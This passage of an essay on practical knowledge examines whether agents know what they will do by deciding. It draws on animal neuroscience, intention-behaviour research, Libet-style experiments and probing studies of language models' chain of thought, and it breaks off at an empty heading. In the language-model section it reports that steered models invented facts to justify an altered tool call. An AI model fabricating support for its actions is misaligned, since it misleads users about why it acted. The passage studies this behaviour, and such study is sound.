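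Some traditions treat the absence of thought as a sign of the best action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* mentions Butcher Ding, from the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, who stops thinking about his work and reaches such harmony with it that it becomes effortless. But a skilled butcher must have some idea where his knife is about to go. If Ding knows this without thinking about it, he is a good example of wordless knowledge of action.

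### The case for language

All these people can talk, however, and could say afterwards what they had meant to do. Hampshire thought this ability was essential. In *Thought and Action*, he held that it makes no sense to ascribe intentions to an animal that can't reflect on its future behaviour and announce it, to itself or to others. In his view, such an animal lacks intentions altogether, not just the means to report them.

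One can support this by asking what would show that an animal had one intention rather than another. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and asked whether it can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. A dog may wait by the door, but it is hard to think of anything it could do on Tuesday that would show it expected him on Thursday. Intentions raise the same difficulty. A person who intends to go to the park on Thursday unless it rains can say so, but if a dog had that intention, nothing it did on Tuesday would reveal it.

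This argument rules out some intentions for an animal without language, but not all. The dog may be unable to intend anything for Thursday and still intend to go through the door when it opens. The limit matters for the decision account because much of what people know by deciding concerns next week or next month. An animal without language might know what it is about to do by deciding it, but have no such knowledge of what it will do later.

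A second argument starts from reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which requires beliefs. He thought that only a creature with the concept of belief could have beliefs, and that animals lack that concept. The philosopher Ralf Stoecker similarly argues that agents must be able to act on arguments, meaning considerations they could reasonably take as grounds for acting. If a reason has to be something the agent could state and defend, a cat has no reason for crouching.

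Setiya describes a view on which acting for a reason involves knowing what that reason is, though he doesn't require the agent to state it. On this view, a cat's crouching is purposive because it serves to catch a bird, but the cat doesn't know that this is why it is crouching.

Philosophers have questioned each step of Davidson's argument. Helen Steward cites research suggesting that children recognise others as agents before they ascribe beliefs to them, which she takes to show that our basic notion of an agent is less demanding than his. Hans-Johann Glock argues that some animals are sensitive to reasons without having thoughts about thoughts. Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe suggest that an animal might keep track of its own state without representing it *as* a state of mind, much as a person can keep her balance without thinking about balance. Requiring language for action also makes it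 hard to explain how children learn to talk, because they learn partly by pointing and reaching, which wouldn't be actions until they could explain them.

Anscombe thought that animals can have intentions but can't express them. People naturally say that a cat is crouching and slinking because it is stalking a bird. But the cat has nothing like the shopper's list, from which we can tell that the margarine in his basket is a mistake. If the cat wanders off, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it changed its mind or never meant to pounce.

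### People with little language or inner speech

If each decision needed a sentence, people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, would also lose much of their ability to act on purpose. In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men whose aphasia had severely damaged their grasp of grammar. All three could still solve arithmetic problems, including ones where they had to use brackets to work out which operation to do first. In *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (2016), a review of such research, Fedorenko and Varley report that even people who have lost almost all their language can solve logic problems and find their way around.

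Many people with intact language also seem to use few words when they think. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The Phenomena of Inner Experience*, had 30 students describe what was in their minds at ten random moments each. The students reported inner speech at about a quarter of those moments, and thoughts without words or images about as often. The proportion of inner speech varied widely between students. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but no worse at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought people do partly by telling themselves what to do next.

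These studies make it very unlikely that people need to put each decision into words. They don't refute Hampshire, because all the participants had learned a language, and he could say that they still had the concepts it gave them. None of the studies tested whether people knew what they would do before they did it. To test Hampshire's claim directly, we need creatures that have never had a language, and a way to find out what they are going to do before they do it.

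### Rats at a fork

Brain recordings can supply such a record. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can record many of these cells at once and work out which place their activity represents. This is usually the animal's current location, but sometimes it is somewhere else.

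*On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes experiments that Johnson and David Redish published in 2007. They recorded 237 neurons from three rats over four sessions in two mazes. In one maze, the rats passed through four T-shaped junctions on the way to food, and after a wrong turn at the last one they had to travel more than three metres before they could try again. The other maze had a single junction, where a high or low tone told them which way to turn. The rats often paused at the important junction. During these pauses, the place represented by the neurons' activity moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other, but not both at once. These "sweeps" each lasted about 0.15 seconds and together took up 9 per cent of the time the rats spent at the junction.

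Johnson reports an average of only 0.7 sweeps a lap. Comparing two arms would take at least two, so the sweeps do not show that the rats were considering their options before each choice. The rats must have made some choices without any sweep that the researchers detected, although recordings of 33 to 72 neurons at a time may well have missed some sweeps.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a more regular pattern, in which activity alternated between two upcoming paths at eight cycles a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation became stronger as the rats approached the decision point, but it didn't seem to control directly which path they took. Activity that represents both paths equally can't settle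 which one the rat will take, so at most it belongs to the stage before a decision.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, came closer to finding a settled destination. They put four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. A rat first had to search for liquid chocolate in a well it couldn't predict, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the rat set off for home from a different well each time, so it had to work out a new route.

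When the rats paused, groups of place cells fired in quick succession, as though tracing a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. Pfeiffer and Foster identified 2,028 of these sequences, recording up to 250 neurons at a time. When a rat was away from home, the most common endpoint of the sequences was the home well. The sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even when the route was new. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to match that path, and the home well appeared in them less. The direction the rat was facing didn't fully explain the match.

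These recordings give researchers something like the list that Anscombe's cat lacked, because they can compare where a sequence leads with where the rat goes. This weakens the argument that nothing could show a wordless animal to have one intention rather than another, at least for journeys that begin within seconds.

Not every sequence that runs ahead of a rat marks a choice. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reports that once rats were choosing correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, sequences just before a choice were more likely to show the correct path than the wrong one. But *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* reports that as rats learned where a reward was, their sequences reached further ahead whether they then found it or went wrong. Errors alone don't rule out a decision, since a person can decide to take the wrong train. Still, the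 finding suggests that sequences partly reflect how familiar the rat has become with the route.

### Crows choosing tools

A rat about to run home doesn't need to think far ahead. To show that an animal has decided what to do later, researchers look for preparations that would be pointless unless it was going to act on them. Western scrub-jays, for example, hide food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast the next morning. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of memory in animals, reports that Canada jays didn't do this, and that critics doubt whether such experiments show true foresight. In other studies, apes have kept tools for later use, but these studies didn't rule out that the apes had simply learned to associate the tools with food.

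The review considers the evidence from crows and jays the strongest, and singles out an experiment reported in *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use* (Boeckle and colleagues, 2020). Its designers, who included leading researchers from both sides of the dispute over whether only humans can imagine their own future, registered their plan in advance. The experiment used two devices, each needing a different tool. The crows first saw one of them with food in it. Five minutes later, with the device gone, they could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they could get at the device. They chose the right tool for the device they had seen, rather than a small piece of food or tools that had been useful before.

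A crow that only liked tools associated with food should have been just as willing to choose the other useful tool. This makes the result better evidence of planning than the ape studies provide, though some researchers still dispute it. But it isn't quite evidence that the crow knew what it was going to do. Seeing the device might have made one tool attractive for the next quarter of an hour, without the crow representing its own later use of that tool. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether the crow's choice of tool affected anything else it did in the meantime.

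### Four conditions for a wordless agent

The man on the bus shows what to look for in an agent that can't say what it has decided. While he thinks about the film, he is in a state that meets four conditions:

1. It settles one option. He is going to get off at his stop, and he doesn't reopen the question at each stop before it.
2. It guides the act. He makes his way to the door, steps round a pushchair and gets off.
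3. It shapes other preparations. He closes his book when the bus passes the church.
4. It prompts correction when his behaviour departs from it. If he stands up a stop early by mistake, he sits down again.

The first three conditions are close to the role Bratman gives intentions in planning, and the fourth comes from Anscombe's shopper. None of them mentions words, so we can apply them to a thermostat, a rat or the internal states of a language model. A state that meets them works much as an intention does. To give the agent knowledge of what it will do, the state must at least also lead reliably to the action.

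A thermostat set to 20 degrees barely meets the first condition. It switches the boiler on when the room cools to 19, so in a thin sense it settles whether to heat the room. But it responds only to the present temperature, so nothing in it at noon settles that the heating will come on at six. A person also chose the 20-degree setting.

A rat's brain activity can predict where it will go. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that while a rat is still in the corridor that leads to both arms of a maze, activity in those two brain regions predicts which way it will turn. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* finds that sequences of activity in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ according to its destination. In some mazes, the activity may identify a route rather than a destination. *Place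 cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes six rats whose place cells fired differently before the rats took two different routes to the same goal.

Predicting a rat's choice better than chance doesn't show that the rat has settled on it, just as a colleague's forecast about Ruth doesn't show that she has decided. One way to tell a settled state from a leaning would be to offer the rat a slightly better reward in the other arm. The rat should switch readily if it was only leaning, but should sometimes stick with its choice if it had settled.

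The second condition requires the state to guide the movement as well as cause it. In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go makes him so nervous that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement but didn't guide it, since his grip would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been stickier. A thermostat meets this condition because it keeps the boiler running until the room reaches 20 degrees, and runs it for longer if someone opens a window.

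To find out whether a rat's brain activity guides its journey, researchers have to interfere with that activity and see how far the journey depends on it. *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* points out that the brain works along many parallel pathways, so activity that comes before an action may contribute little to it. In a 2026 study, *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, researchers used light to switch off the hippocampus while rats were choosing where to go. The rats needed the hippocampus for a version of the task that they solved by using a map of the arena, but not for one that they solved by using directions relative to their own bodies. The title of a 2023 study, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, indicates that an animal can sometimes do without the hippocampus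 even on a new route. The sequences therefore guide some journeys, and other parts of the brain must guide the rest. This is compatible with the second condition, which applies to the whole animal.

An ordinary thermostat fails the third condition, since nothing else happens differently because of what it is going to do. A programmable one might start the boiler at a quarter past five so that the room is warm by six. This is a kind of preparation, but it serves only that one setting. We can learn little from the maze experiments about whether rats meet this condition, because a rat in a maze has almost nothing to prepare. The crow that takes the right tool ten minutes early comes closer, if it takes the tool because it is going to use it.

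The fourth condition is the hardest to test. A thermostat corrects the temperature of the room but not its own behaviour. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep blowing cold air into a cold room, because it has no way to detect that it is cooling a room it was supposed to heat.

Johnson's rats did correct themselves. After a correct turn, they heard a click or a tone as they moved towards the food. If they turned the wrong way and heard no sound, they could turn round, and often did in the maze with the tones. The activity of their place cells then swept towards the feeder ahead and back towards the other arm, much as it had at the junction. But a rat that goes right because it expects food there, and turns back when it hears nothing, has corrected a mistake about where the food is, like a shopper who finds no butter in one shop and tries another. The man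 who stands up a stop early has made a mistake in what he did, because he never meant to get off there.

To show that a rat can correct this second kind of mistake, researchers would need to move it away from where it was heading and see whether it turned back. They might wait until its brain activity indicated the left arm, then use a moving floor to carry it into the right arm, without playing any sound that told it where the food was. If the rat turned back towards the left arm, it could be correcting its course to match its earlier choice, or it could have chosen the left arm afresh. The researchers would therefore also need to check whether its brain activity had indicated the left arm throughout.

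## Do people in fact do what they decide, and know it in time?

The 0.95 chance that Ruth catches her train once she has decided to is an invented figure. Psychologists have measured how often people do what they intend, usually for things like exercise, and their figures are much lower. Neuroscientists have tried to find out when people become aware of what they are about to do. On the decision account, people know what they will do by deciding to do it. That would be false if decisions seldom led to the actions decided on, or if people learned what they had decided only once they were moving.

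### How often intentions lead to action

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between what people say they intend and what they later do, from an analysis that combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies. A correlation of 0 would mean that people who intended to do something were no more likely to do it than anyone else, and 1 would mean that intentions predicted behaviour perfectly. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants.

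These figures don't tell us how likely a person is to do what she intends, because a correlation also depends on how many people act without having intended to. Suppose that in each of two towns, 100 people intend to get a flu jab and 100 don't:

| | Intend to and do | Intend to but don't | Don't intend to but do | Don't intend to and don't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Town A** | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 0.52 |
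| **Town B** | 54 | 46 | 6 | 94 | 0.52 |

The correlation is the same in both towns, but people who intend to get a jab do so nine times out of ten in Town A and only slightly more than half the time in Town B.

Intentions to exercise seem more like those in Town B. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46 per cent of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. In Sheeran's analysis, too, most of the gap between intention and behaviour came from people who intended to act and didn't.

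A correlation also doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. People who already run every week may intend to run but do it out of habit. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore looked at 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So intentions seem to affect what people do, but behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intentions did.

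These results don't refute the decision account, as they would if they showed people failing about as often at everything they decided to do, including easy things they meant to do soon. Sheeran and Webb report that people are more likely to carry out an intention when the action is easier, and keeping up an exercise routine is hard in much the way that giving up smoking is. Some participants may also never have decided anything, since a person can tell a researcher that she intends to exercise more without having settled when, where or whether she will.

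The way researchers measure intention and action can also make the link between them look weaker than it is. Jekauc and colleagues complain that studies often ask about one thing and measure another. A study might ask someone whether she intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then count her minutes of exercise last week. If she had a cold last week, she looks like someone who doesn't do what she intends. They suggest asking her every day from Monday to Friday whether she intends to go to Friday's fitness class, and then recording whether she goes. That would be much closer to Ruth's decision about the six o'clock train.

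Asking her every day would also show whether she still had the intention on Friday. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 71 per cent of the variation in people's daily intentions to be active was within the same person from day to day, rather than between people. So someone who misses the class may have changed her mind on Wednesday. Either way, she didn't know on Monday that she would go. Sheeran and Webb conclude that the best sign that a person will carry out an intention is that it stays the same over time, a better sign than how certain she says she is.

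People sometimes fail to do even easy things they intend to do right away. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot to do what they intended after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when their attention was divided. Ruth has to wait two hours, but the clock on the wall and her appetite can remind her. If knowledge requires reliability, people probably know that they will do many ordinary things by deciding to do them, but they know less about their plans for next month than they think.

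### Do people see their own failures coming?

According to The Psychologist, people predict their peers' actions more accurately than their own. This is surprising, since people know what they themselves have decided to do.

In one study in Epley and Dunning (2000), *Feeling "holier than thou"*, students said whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale. 83 per cent said they would, and they expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to buy one. When the sale came, 43 per cent did. So at most about half of the students who said they would buy a daffodil (43 out of 83) were right.

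The estimate of 56 per cent was closer, but it was about a group. It didn't identify which students would buy a flower, so it doesn't show that a student's friends could have told her what she would do.

The two questions also differ in how a student can answer them. She can only forecast what other students will do, but when asked whether she will buy a daffodil herself, she may consider whether to, as Daniel did about the wedding. If she decides to buy one, her answer can still turn out false because she forgets or has no cash on the day. Or she may think of herself as generous and forecast, without deciding, that she will buy one.

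Researchers could separate decisions from forecasts by changing the wording. They could ask for a decision with "Shall we put you down for one?" and for a forecast with "How many of the last five charity sales did you buy something at, and how likely does that make it that you will this time?" Asking people whether they will do something can also make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question–behaviour effect. We would expect this if some people decide when asked, although there are other explanations.

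Derek Koehler and Connie Poon argued in a 2006 paper that people's predictions of their own behaviour depend too much on what they currently intend. Wudarzewski's *Great Expectations* builds on that paper. In her experiments, reminders usually helped participants do what they meant to, but participants undervalued them when deciding whether to pay for one.

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) tested several explanations of this bias. They found that people knew circumstances could stop them from doing what they intended, but didn't rely on their intentions any less as a result.

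This finding fits the decision account's claim that practical knowledge doesn't rest on evidence about oneself, because people's beliefs about what they will do hardly respond to such evidence even when they have it in mind. But it counts against another part of the account, because a belief that doesn't respond to obstacles will be false whenever they prevent the action. The forgetful man who doubts that he will post his bills may also be less typical than philosophers' use of him suggests, since many forgetful people probably believe that they will post theirs and turn down a reminder.

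### Libet's clock

The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet ran the best-known experiment on when people know what they are about to do. In Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, five students watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After the first revolution, each student flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

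The researchers recorded the electrical activity of the student's brain and of her forearm, which showed when her muscles began to move. Before people move spontaneously, the voltage at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative, a drift called the readiness potential. It is too faint to detect in the recording of a single movement, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

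On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. When they said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. When they had planned some of the movements in advance, it began about a second before. So even for spontaneous movements, the brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to bring about a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

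Many people took this as evidence against free will. Whether or not it is, the decision account allows a decision to start unconsciously and brain activity to lead up to it. Taken at face value, Libet's figures are consistent with the account, because the students were aware of their intention a fifth of a second before they moved. To refute the account, an experiment would have to show that people generally become aware of what they are going to do only when they are already doing it, or that they work out afterwards what they must have decided.

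There are some hints of this in the clock experiments. Three of the five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them. Those movements weren't deliberate in the account's sense, but they show that people can move voluntarily without knowing beforehand that they will. The reported times are also open to doubt. When asked when they had moved, the students gave times about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. They also timed a faint pulse on the hand about 50 milliseconds too early. Allowing for the second error would reduce the 200 milliseconds to 150.

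*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined the results of later studies and found that, across 33 of them, people reported an intention on average 122 milliseconds before they moved. The order of the questions may affect the times people report. In two series of experiments that Braun and colleagues describe, people who had to time their intentions before they had ever timed their movements gave about the same time for both. If the order does matter, the gap between intending and moving in Libet's results may partly reflect what the students had practised reporting.

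The evidence that brain activity comes before the reported intention is also limited, despite its fame. Braun and colleagues estimate the gap at 479 milliseconds, but they found only six studies that measured it, with 53 participants in all. *Lost in time* (2015) reports a replication in which one method of dating the readiness potential placed it after the intention for one participant.

An even more basic problem is that Libet's students had made the relevant decision long before the spot began to move. *The performance of mind* points out that they had already consciously decided to flex a finger, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late. A student could have correctly told a friend at breakfast that she would spend the morning flexing her wrist in a laboratory.

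As for the exact moment, the researchers told the students "to let the urge to act appear on its own" and to note when it did. The students were therefore watching for an urge more than deciding when to move, like the student with the chip if she had sat back and waited. What they learned by watching wasn't practical knowledge, so a delay in it is only weak evidence against the decision account. Libet and colleagues said that their evidence didn't rule out conscious control of acts that follow deliberation.

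### Can a scanner know first?

Later researchers tried to predict what people would choose, not just when they would move. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned people who were freely choosing between a left and a right button. They could predict the choice from brain activity several seconds before people reported making it, with about 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They could predict a patient's decision to move with over 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it.

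An accuracy of 60 per cent is ten percentage points better than tossing a coin, which looks more like detecting a leaning than reading a decision. People who press buttons repeatedly also fall into habits, such as switching sides too often, so predictions based only on their earlier presses might be as accurate as those based on the scans.

Higher accuracy wouldn't refute the decision account either. A person whose decision has been correctly predicted still has to make it, as did the woman whose friend foresaw that she would adopt a child. Predictions from brain activity would threaten the account only if they showed that the decision made no difference, for example if people pressed the left button after deciding to press the right.

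Libet's argument assumes that the start of the readiness potential marks the start of the action. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) sets out and extends. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down at random. If someone has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, she may move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average them, so the average includes only stretches of activity that ended in a crossing.

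Suppose a river floods ten times in a century, and someone averages the water levels for the week before each flood. The average will rise steadily towards the flood, even if it was not yet settled a week earlier that the river would flood. On Schurger's view, the readiness potential rises for the same reason, and the decision is complete only when brain activity crosses the threshold.

Libet and colleagues considered a similar idea in 1983 and replied that something would still have to start the drift towards the threshold, so the brain would still be acting first. But random activity needs no such trigger. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, acknowledge that the noise model isn't the only one that can explain the shape of the readiness potential. In another model, activity climbs steadily, at a rate that varies from one occasion to the next. The start of that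 climb isn't a special event that sets off the movement either.

### A choice that matters

If the readiness potential comes from random drift, it should be weak or absent when people have reasons for their choice. Maoz and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who saw the names of two charities and pressed a key for one of them. In some blocks, they chose which charity should get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed, so the choice was arbitrary.

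People took the first kind of choice seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on it, compared with 1.0 second on an arbitrary choice. These choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

The researchers found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before choices about the $1,000. Brain activity showed the downward slope in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary choices and in 5 before deliberate ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's quicker deliberate choices with her slower arbitrary ones, so the extra thinking time probably doesn't explain it.

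It is harder to show that the readiness potential was completely absent. In the main analysis of deliberate choices, the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, didn't clearly favour the signal's presence or its absence, although some other analyses favoured its absence. A separate signal, linked to preparing one hand rather than the other, was the same for both kinds of choice, as expected, since people pressed the same keys.

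The study makes it risky to draw conclusions about choosing a career, or even a train, from experiments on flexing a wrist. But it doesn't show that participants knew which charity they would choose before they pressed the key. Maoz and colleagues told them to respond as soon as they had decided, which left very little time between the decision and the act, and didn't ask them when they knew.

### Interrupting people before they act

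One way to find out whether people know what they are about to do is to stop them and ask. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, gave 51 touch-typists a category such as animals and a minute to type as many examples as they could. Occasionally, between words, a tone sounded and the screen showed the question "Were you about to type your next word?" Participants who answered yes then had to say which word, or say that they didn't know.

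Participants said yes about half the time, and more often when the next word was probably close. From each person's typing speed, the researchers estimated when she would have started the next word without the interruption. People became as likely to say yes as no about 1.1 seconds before that estimated start in the first experiment, and about 1.3 seconds before it in the second. Both times are far longer than the fifth of a second in Libet's experiment. Typing is also a better example of deliberate action, because people had a purpose in typing one word rather than another.

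The times are only estimates, since nobody can observe when an interrupted action would have begun. The tone might also have prompted some people to choose a word on the spot and then say they had been about to type it. But in the second experiment, which recorded brain activity, a signal resembling the readiness potential was stronger in the last second before the tone when people went on to say yes, so their answers probably weren't just invented in response to the question.

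Gavenas and colleagues found no such difference. Their 24 participants pressed a space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. If they heard a tone, they had to hold back and then say whether they had been preparing to press. The readiness potential before the tone was much the same whether they said yes or no. It appeared before "yes" answers only if the researchers included trials in which people had been too close to pressing to stop.

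The two studies may disagree because pressing a space bar at a random moment is an arbitrary act, whereas typing "newt" in a list of animals is not. The decision account requires that people know what they will do before they act, and the typists' answers are fairly good evidence that they do. The account doesn't depend on which brain signal goes with that knowledge.

These findings are not evidence about how people know what they will do. Grice and Paul could say that the typists inferred what they would type from having settled on a word. More precise timing wouldn't show whether the typists made this inference, because either way they would know after deciding and before typing.

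## Is a language model's action settled before it writes its reasoning?

To find out whether typists knew their next word, researchers had to stop them and ask. Researchers can also stop a language model at any point, but they can then record all its internal activity and rerun it from there with one thing changed. They can therefore look for a decision directly, although it is hard to tell a decision from a leaning.

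A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the network runs again. Many recent models write out reasoning, or a "chain of thought", before they answer. Some can also act by calling a tool, which means writing a command for another program to carry out, such as looking up the weather.

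To produce those probabilities, the network first computes thousands of other numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model will go on to call a tool. To test whether the pattern a probe detects affects the model's behavior, they can use steering. They take the average activations from cases where the model called a tool, subtract the average from cases where it didn't, and add the difference to the activations in a new case. If the model then calls a tool when it otherwise wouldn't have, the added pattern affects what it does.

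### Are the probabilities predictions or decisions?

Suppose someone asks a language model which wine to order, and it gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "white" 0.3. In the first stage of training, such numbers are predictions, because the model is learning to predict the next word in text by other writers. When the model writes its own text, it has no other writer to predict, and the 0.7 sets the chance that "red" comes next. The 0.7 therefore can't be wrong about that chance, unlike a waiter's estimate of what a diner will choose.

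The 0.7 isn't a decision either, because a decision settles the question, and nothing in the network has settled on "white" or "red" before the draw. It is more like the leaning of a diner who is still choosing, except that the diner ends her own indecision, whereas here a random draw outside the network ends it. The word then becomes part of the text, and the network uses it in everything it computes afterwards. Some programs always pick the most probable token, in which case the probabilities do settle the next word, and a split of 0.51 to 0.49 settles it as firmly as one of 0.99 to 0.01.

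Several next words can be probable even when they all lead to the same action. For example, the model might begin its answer with "Red" or "I'd" and recommend the red either way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes how to check this by going back through a finished text, swapping in other probable tokens one position at a time, and letting the model continue from each. At some positions, which the paper calls "forking tokens", changing a single token changes the outcome. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar measure of how much each new token changes what the model would go on to write. As long as a later token could still determine which of two actions the model takes, neither action is settled. If almost every continuation leads to the same tool call, something earlier may have settled it.

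### Reading a choice in advance

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with lists of tools, which sometimes included a suitable tool and sometimes didn't. They trained probes to predict, from the activations just before the first word of reasoning, whether the model would call a tool. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen request that led to a tool call above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. The score dropped soon after the reasoning began but was close to 1 by the end.

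Steering changed the action in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the requests. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers steered it towards calling a tool, its reasoning shifted from playing music to adjusting the sound, and it set the volume to 100. Steered models often invented facts to support the new action. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the action, so the changes weren't just the result of disturbing the network.

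Steering is weaker evidence of an early decision than it looks, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning. The pattern they added clearly affects the action, but it may do so by changing the reasoning one sentence at a time, which could happen even if the model hadn't chosen an action before it started writing.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a method closer to interrupting a typist. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. The average hides large differences between tasks:

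| Task | Cases where Qwen3-4B's answer never changed, ignoring brief flips |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 23.5% |

An answer can stay the same without having been settled early. If you ask someone for the capital of France at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, she will say "Paris" each time because she recalls the answer whenever you ask, not because she settled at nine what she would say at eleven. Similarly, a forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to act at that point, and the model may work this out afresh each time.

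### Decisions that form during the reasoning

In Mendi and Bent (2026), *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and chose whether to speak up, for example because the group had accepted a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicting this decision from the model's activations scored 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little information about the decision beyond the text. The probe's score was still close to its starting level three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of short extracts, they found a modest early signal beyond the text.

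A probe at the end of the reasoning may partly be detecting what the model has just written, such as "so I should stay silent". Mendi and Bent therefore also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. They compared decisions made after the first half of the real reasoning with decisions made after neutral filler. Those made after the real half were closer to the decisions the model made with its full reasoning. The effect was modest, but it suggests that the reasoning helped determine the decisions.

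Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal on a grid, one square at a time. A probe of the model's activations identified the next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But the probe was better at identifying the next five moves before the reasoning than after it. Before the reasoning, it got all five right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network from the general layout and route towards the next step. If so, the model had a rough route before it reasoned, but its next move was often not yet settled.

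In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when the model commits to a move. They used the same model on a similar grid, with a locked door and a key. At many points in the reasoning, they made the model choose a move and recorded which of the four moves was most probable. The commitment point is the earliest point from which the most probable move stays the same. If the most probable moves were left, up, left, left and left, the commitment point would be the third.

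Across 1,276 decisions, the typical commitment point was about halfway through the reasoning, and the preferred move had changed six times on average before then. When the model also announced a move in its reasoning, the preference had almost always stabilised first, typically 523 tokens earlier. In this task, then, the action was usually settled partway through the reasoning, if "settled" means only that the preference stopped changing.

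That is a weak sense of "settled". Researchers can identify a commitment point only afterwards, just as we can say only on Friday that someone last changed her mind on Wednesday. She may have stuck to her plan since then only because nobody suggested anything else. Okcu and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second choice was correct. The model switched every time when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

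### Why the results differ

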